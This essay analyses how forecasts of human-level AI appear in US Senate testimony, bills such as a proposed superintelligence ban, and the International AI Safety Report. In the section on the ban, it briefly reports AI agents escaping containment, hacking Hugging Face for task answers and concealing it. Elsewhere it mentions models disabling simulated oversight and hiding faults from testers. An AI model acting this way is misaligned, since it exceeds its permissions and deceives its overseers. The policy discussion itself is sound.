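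The date matters more for his remedies. Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. He also proposed smaller steps, including a registry of advanced AI chips and more money to enforce export controls. A registry is cheap enough to set up decades early, but a global agreement to hold back a profitable technology is too expensive for that. A government that expected human-level AI in 2060 could reasonably fund the research first and negotiate the agreement later.

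The sceptical statement came from Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* compared fears of "God-like AI" to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The phrase "God-like AI" came from an article by the investor Ian Hogarth, which Russell had cited four months earlier for its figures on investment in AGI and for an unnamed researcher's view that AGI was already possible.

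The collider is an imperfect comparison because several of the people building advanced AI have themselves warned that it could be catastrophic. Russell noted that all three witnesses in July, including the head of an AI company, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Omaar didn't call the fears baseless. She wrote that some experts warn about AGI while others dismiss the risk, and that policymakers cannot know which group is right. They would therefore have to deal with the possibility that the risk is real.

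She suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for AGI, watch for the first system to pass them, alert other countries and prepare a plan for that event. Like the milestones that the American council favoured in 2016, this approach doesn't require officials to rely on a predicted year. But the institute would alert countries only after somebody had built AGI, which is too late for anyone who shares Bourgon's fears. It would be more useful if it also tested for the abilities likely to come just before AGI.

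Omaar gave no date for AGI. She cited a survey of experts, but it was about which disaster scenarios they found plausible. She could have quoted the newest published survey's medians of 2060 for HLMI or 2164 for full automation of labour, either of which would have made the danger look remote. Perhaps she saw little point, since policymakers can't tell from a median which experts are right. The Senate AI Working Group later wrote that the forums had helped it identify areas of agreement and disagreement for its policy roadmap, so statements like hers could reach an official document.

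### Toner's case for preparing now

In September 2024, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology testified to the same Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on what people inside AI companies think. She had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that insiders and the public differed most over AGI, which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human. She said people in policy circles often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while scientists and engineers at AI companies treated it as a serious goal. Many of these scientists and engineers thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three.

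Toner reported other people's beliefs without adopting them as her own forecast, and wrote that she did not know how long the world had to prepare for smarter-than-human AI. She based the figures on her time on the board and her contacts in the industry. A senator could not tell from "many" and "some" whether the one-to-three-year group was a tenth of the staff or half. In a footnote, she quoted a 2024 article in which Bengio and others asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next, though they also gave no probability in that passage.

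Her explanation of the disagreement is more useful than the dates. She wrote that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there is no high-quality, neutral way to decide between them. She also told the senators that researchers have no agreed, scientifically grounded way to measure how fast AI is approaching AGI.

A timeline survey doesn't fill that gap, because an average of experts' answers doesn't show whose reasons are better. Toner did not mention surveys, and this may or may not be why.

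She argued for action because companies were spending billions of dollars to build machines that can do more and more human work, and were making progress. Many of the people involved, she said, thought success could be incredibly dangerous. She added that nobody knew how to measure the risk well or how to control systems smarter than people, and that competition pushed every company to move fast. But she said some policies were light enough to adopt at once and would help with both present and future problems. She concluded that waiting to see what happens was "totally inadequate".

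She recommended that developers of high-stakes AI disclose how they train and test their systems, that Congress support independent audits and research on measurement, and that the law protect employees who report dangers. She also wanted more technical experts in government and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. As a later step, she favoured "if-then" commitments, under which a company or regulator takes a stronger measure once a system shows a specified ability.

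Hardly any of this depends on AGI arriving in a particular year. Whistleblower protection would be worth having even if AGI were impossible, and an "if-then" commitment is triggered by a test result, whenever that comes. Toner needs only the weak claim that human-level AI in the next decade or two is a real possibility. The survey AI Impacts published in January 2024 would have supported that claim. It gave a 10% chance of HLMI by the end of her shortest range, and a 50% chance by only three years after the end of her longest. Even for full automation of labour, it gave a 10% chance by 2037, which is within her 20 years. AGI as she describes it is also vaguer than either of those milestones and probably easier to reach.

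The expected arrival date also matters in judging whether a company is doing enough about safety. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI's safety procedures adequately protected the public. She replied that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong.

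The argument also depends on the measures imposing little burden. Toner told the senators that the measures would in no way impede innovation, but a company facing audits and new liability might disagree. If the burden is large, Congress has to weigh it against the chance that AGI comes soon, and the probability of AGI by a given year would then matter a good deal.

In 2016 the White House's technology committee had pointed to a similar overlap between present and future needs, and concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. Toner used the overlap to argue that Congress had no excuse for delay. Both conclusions follow if the same policies serve present and future needs. They differ mostly over whether the government was already carrying out those policies, and in 2024 Toner thought it plainly wasn't.

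### How a senator repeated the dates

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, testified alongside Toner. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He believed it was plausible that someone could build such a system in as little as three years.

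Saunders presented his estimate as his own judgement and supported it with an example. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. OpenAI's previous system could not have qualified for it, but the new one, announced days before the hearing, performed at gold-medal level. This is a measured result that a senator can easily understand, although a competition tests only a small part of most jobs. "Plausible in as little as three years" describes the early end of Saunders's range, September 2027, and he gave no median.

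Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, discussed when AGI might arrive before any witness had spoken. He said that AGI in 10 or 20 years was no longer far off, and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" before the committee. He told his colleagues that they had no time to lose. Toner's statement had attributed the estimate of one to three years to some people at AI companies, and had given it as the short end of a range that reached 20 years. Blumenthal left out the qualification "some" and presented the shortest estimate as the latest.

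Reporters and campaigners then made stronger claims than the witnesses had. The Decoder's headline, *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, used Saunders's figure but left out the word "plausible". A Time opinion article quoted Toner's testimony and called AGI "an impending reality", although Toner had asked senators to prepare because nobody knew when AGI would come.

Blumenthal used the dates to add urgency to a framework he and Hawley had already drafted, which included licences, an independent oversight body and liability for harm. Much of his opening speech was about that framework, the conduct of the companies and the lessons of social media. The two senators' first questions were about shrinking safety teams, OpenAI's internal procedures and competition with China, and neither asked Toner how many insiders expected AGI within three years. The other two witnesses, David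 Evan Harris and Margaret Mitchell, gave no date for AGI in their opening statements.

Hawley said he valued this panel because its witnesses had seen the technology from inside but didn't share the large financial interest of the executives who had testified earlier. That is a sensible reason to believe them about how a company treats its safety staff, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts, since people who leave a company because they fear its technology may expect that technology to arrive sooner than their former colleagues do.

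By June 2025, members of the House of Representatives were raising such fears. At a hearing on why American AI must lead, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was more impressed by Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research. If AI systems take over much of the research, progress could speed up sharply, and a forecast based on the pace so far would give an arrival date too late to serve as a warning.

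### Evidence about AI already in use

Legislators and witnesses do cite surveys on other subjects. At the 2024 hearing, Blumenthal mentioned one showing that children were already using AI to make sexually explicit images of their classmates. Toner told Hawley about surveys in which consumers said they were less likely to use a product described as containing AI. Like the employers in the British recruitment survey, these respondents were reporting on the present.

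Legislators often cite experiments on AI. At a September 2023 hearing, published as the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Mitt Romney described a study in which consultants with access to AI mostly produced better work than those without it, but he was still more worried than hopeful about AI. Jeff Alstott of RAND warned the same senators that algorithms, hardware, investment and the workforce were all still advancing. He proposed requiring owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them to the government. Officials can already count chips without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

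Evidence of this kind can also support caution. In June 2026, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the Senate Banking Committee that the popular debate had run ahead of the research (Rinehart 2026, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*). He began with the history of electric power, which American factories started to adopt in the 1890s. It did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the change was complete only in the 1940s. Most of the gains came after firms had learned to reorganise production around electric motors.

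He then described what researchers had measured. Customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour, and the least skilled gained about 34%. In a separate trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The second result is a reason to be cautious about people's impressions of AI, but the trial tested tools from early 2025, which were badly out of date by the hearing.

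Rinehart's evidence doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, which are about feasibility, not adoption. Machines could be capable of every task in 2047 and still take many years to change the economy. It is hard to judge how many from the history of electricity, because people had to learn to use electricity and reorganise their work around it, whereas a machine that met the definition of HLMI could do the reorganising itself. History is therefore a better guide to the next few years of AI in offices than to what would follow human-level AI. Rinehart recommended that Congress plan for several scenarios, as the British science office had done in 2023.

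### Executives' forecasts in a Senate bill

American bills often begin with findings, which are statements of fact that the sponsor wants Congress to endorse. A sponsor who finds the surveys persuasive could cite them there.

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate in February 2026 that AI and robotics were the start of the most profound technological revolution in world history (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its first finding quotes or describes nine business leaders and Geoffrey Hinton, and its second lists calls from executives and researchers for regulation or a pause, but neither cites a survey of researchers.

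Several of the findings include timeframes. Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Bill Gates thought people would not be needed "for most things" over the next decade, and Jim Farley, the head of Ford, expected half of all white-collar jobs to be lost within a decade.

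These forecasts describe several different events, none of which is the arrival of AGI or HLMI. Replacing half of entry-level office jobs would require much less of AI than performing every task or every occupation. Forecasts of job losses also depend on an assumption about how fast employers will adopt AI. Replacing Suleyman's 18 months with the survey's 2047 would therefore have changed the meaning of Sanders's claim.

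The findings also omit when Amodei and Suleyman made their predictions, so a legislator who reads the bill in 2027 could not tell from the text whether "the next 12 to 18 months" had passed. Sanders did give years for several of the quotations in which executives call for regulation or a pause.

As drafted, the findings would remain true even if the executives' predictions turned out to be wrong, because they record only what the executives said. Congress would find, for example, that Suleyman said most white-collar work would soon disappear. Quoting the executives also makes the bill awkward for their companies to oppose, since it repeats their own leaders' warnings. But the executives have a financial interest in AI, and Sanders drew attention to that interest by including the personal fortunes of five of them.

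The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met certain conditions. Those laws would have to require government review of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead without local consent. Early forecasts of job losses support the conditions about workers but are irrelevant to those about electricity bills and the climate, so most of the bill does not depend on the executives being right about the date.

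### Extinction risks in place of dates

Hinton put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. This is an estimate of risk with no date attached, but it is easy to confuse with a forecast of timing when both appear in the same list. Someone could accept or reject Hinton's estimate whether they expect AGI in 2028 or in 2100.

Toner put the dates in the main text and the risks in a footnote, where she quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Amodei's figure includes disasters short of extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hinton's, but a legislator who sees both may well treat them as estimates of the same risk.

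In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An advocate of urgent action might prefer that figure to the median forecast of 2047 for human-level AI, because it sounds alarming whatever the date. It would also be an easy reply to a sceptic who quoted the survey's later dates, since the same respondents supplied both.

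### A ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Casar cited the pace of progress in the four years since the first version of ChatGPT, an argument that does not depend on a forecast.

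Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors' announcement also referred to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assigned task, and tried to hide what they were doing. Legislators can use this attack far more easily than a survey, because it has already happened. It is strong evidence that companies can lose control of present systems, though it doesn't show how close superintelligence is.

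When Sanders presented the bill on 23 September, he argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and they also talked about outcomes. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path.

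*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, AI well beyond human level, because a system that only matches human performance would qualify. The ban would therefore begin to apply at roughly the stage whose arrival researchers forecast in surveys on human-level AI.

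The bill might apply much sooner, because it would also prohibit systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has these traits. If he is right, companies would have to withdraw existing products, and a forecast of human-level AI in 2030 or 2047 would make no difference to when the law took effect.

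An estimate of when superintelligence will arrive would matter more to the case for the temporary pause than to the case for the permanent ban. Banning something a century away would sacrifice almost nothing today. A pause would immediately delay useful systems, and Casar himself hoped for medical breakthroughs from AI. That delay is easier to justify the sooner superintelligence might arrive. The sponsors argued that companies were already losing control, which, if accepted, supports a pause without any forecast.

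The bill defines its threshold by ability, so it does not depend on forecasts, but someone would have to decide when a system has crossed it. Companies would have a strong reason to dispute that decision, because violations could in some cases carry up to 20 years in prison. Toner had told the Senate two years earlier that researchers had no agreed way to compare the capabilities of AI models or to measure progress towards AGI. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would need agreed methods before it could enforce the ban. Omaar, a sceptic, suggested an institute to develop tests for AGI, which would be a reasonable place to start.

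## International scientific assessments

An international assessment is a report in which experts from many countries summarise the science for governments. The main one on AI safety began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and his team published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

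None of the three editions of the International AI Safety Report gives a survey date for human-level AI in its chapter on future capabilities. Both full editions cite the AI Impacts survey, but in support of sentences about losing control of AI that contain no figures. If timeline surveys belong in any official text, they probably belong in this one, because it is meant to summarise research and few other studies have asked thousands of AI researchers what they expect. The British department that issued the 2025 edition in its research series had also quoted survey figures in its own paper for the Bletchley summit.

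### Three speeds and no dates

The interim edition reported that experts thought AI capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It traced the disagreement to whether developers can keep making rapid progress by training existing kinds of system with more computing power and data, or will need conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing is unpredictable.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed, kept the three speeds of AI progress and added that both expert opinion and the available evidence supported each one. It gave no probabilities, so readers learn that extremely rapid progress has some support among experts, but not what share of them expect it.

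The assessment comes closest to the timeline surveys' question when it discusses whether developers could reach broadly human-level AI on most cognitive tasks by scaling up and refining existing techniques. Researchers who think so cite scaling laws, which describe how performance improves regularly as developers use more computing power, and the many early weaknesses that scale has already fixed. Critics answer that current systems rely at least partly on memorisation and lack common sense, causal reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. The assessment also mentions OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, as a possible way around the limits that critics describe.

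Resolving this dispute about method would not establish when human-level AI will arrive, because someone who thinks breakthroughs are necessary might expect them in five years or in fifty. Russell, a senior adviser to the report, had told the Senate that more data and computing power would probably not be enough, but he still wanted legislators to prepare immediately.

The report gave figures for the inputs to AI development. Developers had been using about four times more computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms had made training about three times more efficient each year. If the growth in computing power continued, developers would train models in 2030 with about 10,000 times as much as they had used for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. The report described this as probably feasible, but forecast that shortages of data, chips, money or electricity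 would slow the growth after the 2020s. Officials can use such figures to plan electricity supply but not to predict when human-level AI will arrive because, as the report acknowledged, it is unclear how much more capable the extra computing power will make the models.

The edition was slightly out of date when it appeared. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, before publication. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. Elsewhere, the edition says that progress on widely used tests had often exceeded experts' expectations.

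That is a reason, though not a very strong one, to suspect that a survey median may be too late. A test is much narrower than a job, so experts could underestimate how soon AI will pass tests and still correctly judge when human-level AI will arrive. But the evidence would have been useful to anyone who already had the 2047 figure from another source and wanted to know which way it was likely to be wrong.

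### The survey behind one sentence

One claim about timing in the 2025 edition is based on a timeline survey. It appears in the section on loss of control, which covers scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This concern dates back to the beginnings of computer science, but according to the section it had recently become more prominent, partly because some researchers now believed that highly capable AI "could be developed sooner than previously thought".

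They cited three sources for this. The first is the 2024 article in *Science* that Toner quoted to the Senate, on which Bengio was the lead author. The second is Bengio's written statement to the same AI Insight Forum that Bourgon and Omaar addressed. The third is the preprint of AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Of the three, the survey is the best evidence for this sentence. "Sooner than previously thought" describes a change of opinion, and AI Impacts had measured one when its median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047. "Some researchers" understates the result, since the average of the whole sample shifted. But to find the figure, a minister would have had to look up reference 588 and open the paper.

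A figure would have been particularly useful in this section, because the writers made the timing of the danger depend on the speed of progress. If progress is extremely rapid, they wrote, nobody can rule out that AI will become capable enough for loss of control within the next several years. If it is any slower, that is unlikely. Their reasoning amounts to a short formula:

P(danger soon) ≈ P(extremely rapid progress) × P(danger soon, given extremely rapid progress)

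Here "danger soon" means AI gains the necessary abilities within several years, and slower progress adds little to the total. The source gives neither of the probabilities on the right, so the answer could be one in five or one in a thousand.

The AI Impacts survey's estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is a rough starting point for the first of them. It is rough because the same respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance only by 2037, and because an AI system might be able to escape control long before it could do every human task. Knowing both years would still give a reader some idea of the size of the risk.

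The assessment also discussed how early to prepare. If progress is extremely rapid and AI systems often hide their faults from testers, waiting until the risk is clear might leave too little time to prepare. But the assessment also advised policymakers to consider the cost of preparing for something that may never happen. Russell's argument to the Senate depends on the same comparison.

The chapter on jobs came closer to giving a date. It reported that some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, citing two works by Anton Korinek on scenarios for AGI. It also cited Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser to the report, for the opposing view that no such leap is imminent. Economists are a sensible source here because wages depend on how widely automation is adopted as well as whether it is feasible.

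### What the 2026 edition measures and forecasts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the question to what AI may be able to do by 2030. This largely explains why the chapter leaves out the survey's median date for human-level AI, 2047, but not why it also leaves out 2027, the year by which the survey put the chance of human-level AI at 10%.

The chapter relies mainly on trends. Trends seem more solid than surveys because they start from measurements, but they can also produce very different numbers. The chapter's opening puts the possible growth in training compute by 2030 at 125-fold, while its main text puts it at roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures fit growth of about five times a year, which gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five, so they probably have different starting points. The chapter's estimate for algorithmic efficiency is wider still, at a two- to sixfold gain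 each year. Over five years, the low end would multiply efficiency by 32 and the high end by nearly 7,800.

The trend that says most about what AI can do comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers assembled 170 tasks in software and research, from quick bug fixes to projects lasting days, and used the time a human expert needs as the measure of difficulty. They then found the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time. In 2025 this was about 30 minutes, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years. If the doubling continues, the length after *m* months is:

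L = 30 minutes × 2^(m/7)

After four years this gives about 58 hours, or a little over seven working days. After five years it gives about 190 hours, or more than a working month. Bengio and colleagues reasonably summarised this as tasks lasting several days by 2030, but extending the period by one year more than triples the result.

They also listed reasons for doubt. An 80% success rate is too low for many professional uses, and success falls quickly as tasks get longer. Models that completed half of the tasks lasting two and a half hours completed fewer than a quarter of those lasting four hours. The tasks also left out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. So far, though, progress has at least kept up with the trend. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

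This measure's weakness is that its tasks come from a field in which AI is unusually good. According to the assessment, projections for other kinds of work are scarce, and nobody knows how far the gains will extend to fields where training data is limited or success is hard to judge. Timeline surveys cover all human work, though their answers may be unreliable.

The assessment includes several expert forecasts, so it did not exclude them on principle. It cites median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Like 2047, these are medians from a survey of experts, but they concern results that anyone can check.

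### Six years of progress in two

The 2026 edition includes one forecast directly relevant to timelines, from a pilot study that METR published in 2025. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among superforecasters.

Bengio and colleagues added that the forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on projects lasting a month. They did not specify which group this figure describes. It presumably comes from the superforecasters or from both groups together, since the AI specialists' estimate was already 20%. If it comes from the superforecasters, their estimate more than doubled when they assumed this level of capability. Much of their doubt would then be about whether AI will become that capable,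 and less about what would follow.

AI specialists thought the speed-up two and a half times as likely as the generalists did, which shows policymakers how much the choice of expert matters. The specialists know more about the technology, but they may also have entered the field because they expected it to move fast. This was a pilot study, so neither figure deserves much weight by itself.

A threefold speed-up would bring any date extrapolated from past progress much closer. AI Impacts' respondents implied that their own areas of AI would reach human level in 19 years if the pace stayed the same. At three times the pace, that would take a little over six years. An 8% or 20% chance of such a speed-up is high enough to matter to a government planning for the 2030s.

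The evidence that AI could speed up its own development was mixed when the assessment was completed. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than people given two hours and worse than people given eight. The assessment also described delays that faster coding would not remove, such as the time needed to learn whether a new algorithm improves a model.

### The four OECD scenarios

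For its overall picture of 2030, the assessment used four scenarios that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had developed from current trends, published evidence and expert judgement. For each scenario, the OECD described what AI can do in 2030, explained how that could come about after 2025 and gave a parallel from the history of technology.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens after 2025 | Historical parallel |
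|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Existing methods reach fundamental limits, investment drops or breakthroughs fail to come | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting much faster after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own mistakes | More computing power still helps, but less than before, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
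| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Larger training runs and new algorithms overcome current weaknesses | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | A human-level remote worker that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Major breakthroughs follow, and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

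The OECD described every scenario by much the same abilities, including whether AI can learn new skills, remember, stay coherent through long tasks and act in the physical world. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, but it also means they differ mainly in how far AI has advanced. The British science office's five scenarios of 2023 also varied in ownership, safety, public use and international cooperation, so they are more useful to a department that wants to know what happens if one company controls powerful AI.

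The accelerating scenario, the OECD's fastest, is the closest in the 2026 edition to the milestones in the timeline surveys. It is somewhat easier to reach than HLMI because its robots still mostly lag behind people at physical work. The AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. This implies that the chance by 2030 is a little over one in ten for HLMI and somewhat under one in ten for FAOL, both of which are more demanding than the OECD scenario.

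The OECD called all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues reported little expert consensus on which was most likely. "Plausible" can fairly describe a chance of one in fifty, one in ten or one in two, and a government might respond very differently to each.

Ten months after the OECD published its four scenarios, the stalling scenario no longer fits, because it had rapid gains ending after 2025 and they continued in 2026. How much more likely this makes the other three depends on how likely a stall was to begin with. If all four scenarios started at 25%, each of the remaining three is now at about 33%. If the stall started at 4%, the others have barely changed. The OECD gave no starting probabilities, so planners can rule out the stall but can't calculate how much more weight to give the other scenarios.

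The advice accompanying the scenarios is close to what the American council recommended in 2016. Bengio and colleagues called contingency planning across several scenarios essential, because governments could underestimate new abilities or overreact to advances of little practical use. They also suggested monitoring concrete signs of change, such as how AI performs on realistic tasks and whether it shows new kinds of ability.

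### The same survey in a different argument

The 2026 edition's section on loss of control again cites the AI Impacts survey, but now to show that experts differ over how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. It cites a 2025 survey by S. Field, on why AI experts disagree about existential risk, for the same point. The section drops the earlier claim that some researchers expect highly capable AI sooner, and says instead that recent improvements in capabilities have revived the old concerns.

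Replacing opinions about the future with measurements of current systems was probably an improvement. By 2026 the available evidence included laboratory tests in which models had disabled simulated oversight, and a steady increase in how long AI agents could work alone. There was much less evidence of this kind when AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023.

The new citation is harder to defend because it omits the survey's figures on how experts divide. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The assessment reports only that some experts consider such outcomes plausible and others do not. Readers could mistake either group for a small minority, though the survey found that both were large.

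The survey is also an imprecise measure of this dispute, because loss of control is only one route to such an outcome, but it was evidently considered relevant enough to cite.

### Research priorities without a forecast

Several people who worked on the international report also worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a shorter international text about which safety research to do first. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed after a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann present the text as a complement to the international report.

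The executive summary argues for urgency by citing developments that had already happened, not a survey of AI timelines. Revenue from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year, and new AI abilities had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Developers were also increasingly using AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight works.

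On common tests, models that anyone can download were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. This lag is more useful to a regulator than a date for AGI, because it shows roughly how long a dangerous ability will stay with a few companies after one of them develops it. Casper and Mindermann conclude from this that society has to prepare for misuse as well as try to prevent it.

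Research priorities depend partly on timing. If AI that can evade oversight is two years away, funders should favour methods that companies can use almost immediately. If it is thirty years away, they can back slower, more fundamental work. The contributors agreed on what is most urgent now, which is easier than agreeing on how much time is left.

### Reasons for leaving the medians out

There are good reasons for an international assessment not to print a survey median, the most basic being that human-level AI is hard to define. The HLMI and FAOL medians are 69 years apart, and a writer who printed one would have to explain the other. Bengio's team also doubted that broad comparisons between AI and people are useful, because AI does very well at some tasks and badly at others that seem easier. If that unevenness lasts, there may be no single moment at which AI reaches human level.

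The survey was also ageing, since its respondents had answered in October 2023, fifteen months before the first full edition and more than two years before the second. Old opinions are a poor guide in a field where a model can pass a supposedly unreachable test between a report's completion and its publication.

Reporters might well have presented a quoted median as a year that thirty governments had endorsed, because representatives of about thirty countries advised on each edition. The contributors could not have agreed on a date themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AGI may be 5 to 20 years away, was a senior adviser to both full editions. Sayash Kapoor, who argues with Arvind Narayanan that organisations and regulators need years to adapt however fast the technology moves, was in both writing groups. The writers had to summarise evidence without recommending policies, and a prominent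 date can easily look like a recommendation to hurry or to wait.

These are strong reasons not to endorse a date but weaker reasons to leave out the surveys, because the international assessment routinely reported views it did not endorse, including LEAP's medians and the pilot study's probabilities. The British science office had described the surveys briefly, with caveats, in 2023. The international assessment could have done the same and added that the answers were old.

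### What a reader loses

"Experts disagree" is a claim about what experts think, and a survey is the obvious way to support it. Without one, readers have to guess how opinion divides. "Some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a 95 to 5 split. Most people will probably assume something close to even, so when only a few experts dissent, readers will overestimate how many do.

The loss is greater for timing than for most subjects because researchers disagree so widely about it. The AI Impacts figures are also confusing, but they give officials specific numbers to dispute.

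If the existing surveys were too old or too badly worded, Bengio's team could have collected opinions itself. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI polled experts for its 2024 report, so an international body can do this. The team had about 100 contributors, along with nominees from governments that disagree on many issues. An anonymous poll of them on the four OECD scenarios would have shown how people who had just spent months reviewing the evidence divided over it, which no timeline survey can do. The results would not have represented AI researchers in general, since organisers and governments chose the participants.

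Governments can prepare for all four scenarios with cheap measures such as monitoring, which are worth having in any of them. But a finance ministry that must choose between retraining office workers over twenty years and preparing for AI that can do their jobs by 2030 will have to decide how likely each scenario is. If the assessment gives no probabilities, its officials will use their own, or those of a company that has briefed them.

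## Urgency, caution and the presentation of uncertainty

In 2016 the White House quoted a median of 2040 and saw little need to change policy. In 2023 a British department quoted a 10% chance by 2035 and called for more research. Neither conclusion follows from the forecast alone, because officials also need to know how long preparation takes and the consequences of acting too early or too late. AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

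### The argument for starting now

The argument for urgency usually goes like this:

1. Human-level AI could arrive soon, or experts now expect it sooner than they did.
2. Preparing for it takes years.
3. Being caught unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.
4. So governments should begin now.

A timeline survey is evidence only about when human-level AI will arrive. How long it takes to prepare depends on the policy, and people who have passed laws or run public programmes know more about that than computer scientists do. A regulator could probably start collecting incident reports within months. Expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

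The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, but this shift strengthens an advocate's case for urgency only if researchers react too slowly to news, in which case more moves in the same direction are likely. Otherwise, a forecast of 2047 leaves the same amount of time to prepare whatever the previous forecast was. Researchers may well react too slowly, since progress on AI tests has often beaten experts' expectations, but one large shift doesn't establish that they do.

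For anyone worried about early arrival, the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance is also more relevant than the median. Grace and colleagues report that this year moved only from 2029 to 2027. In the 2016 survey it was about 2025, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put a 10% chance nine years ahead. The date hardly moved over seven years, so the time remaining before it fell from nine years to about four.

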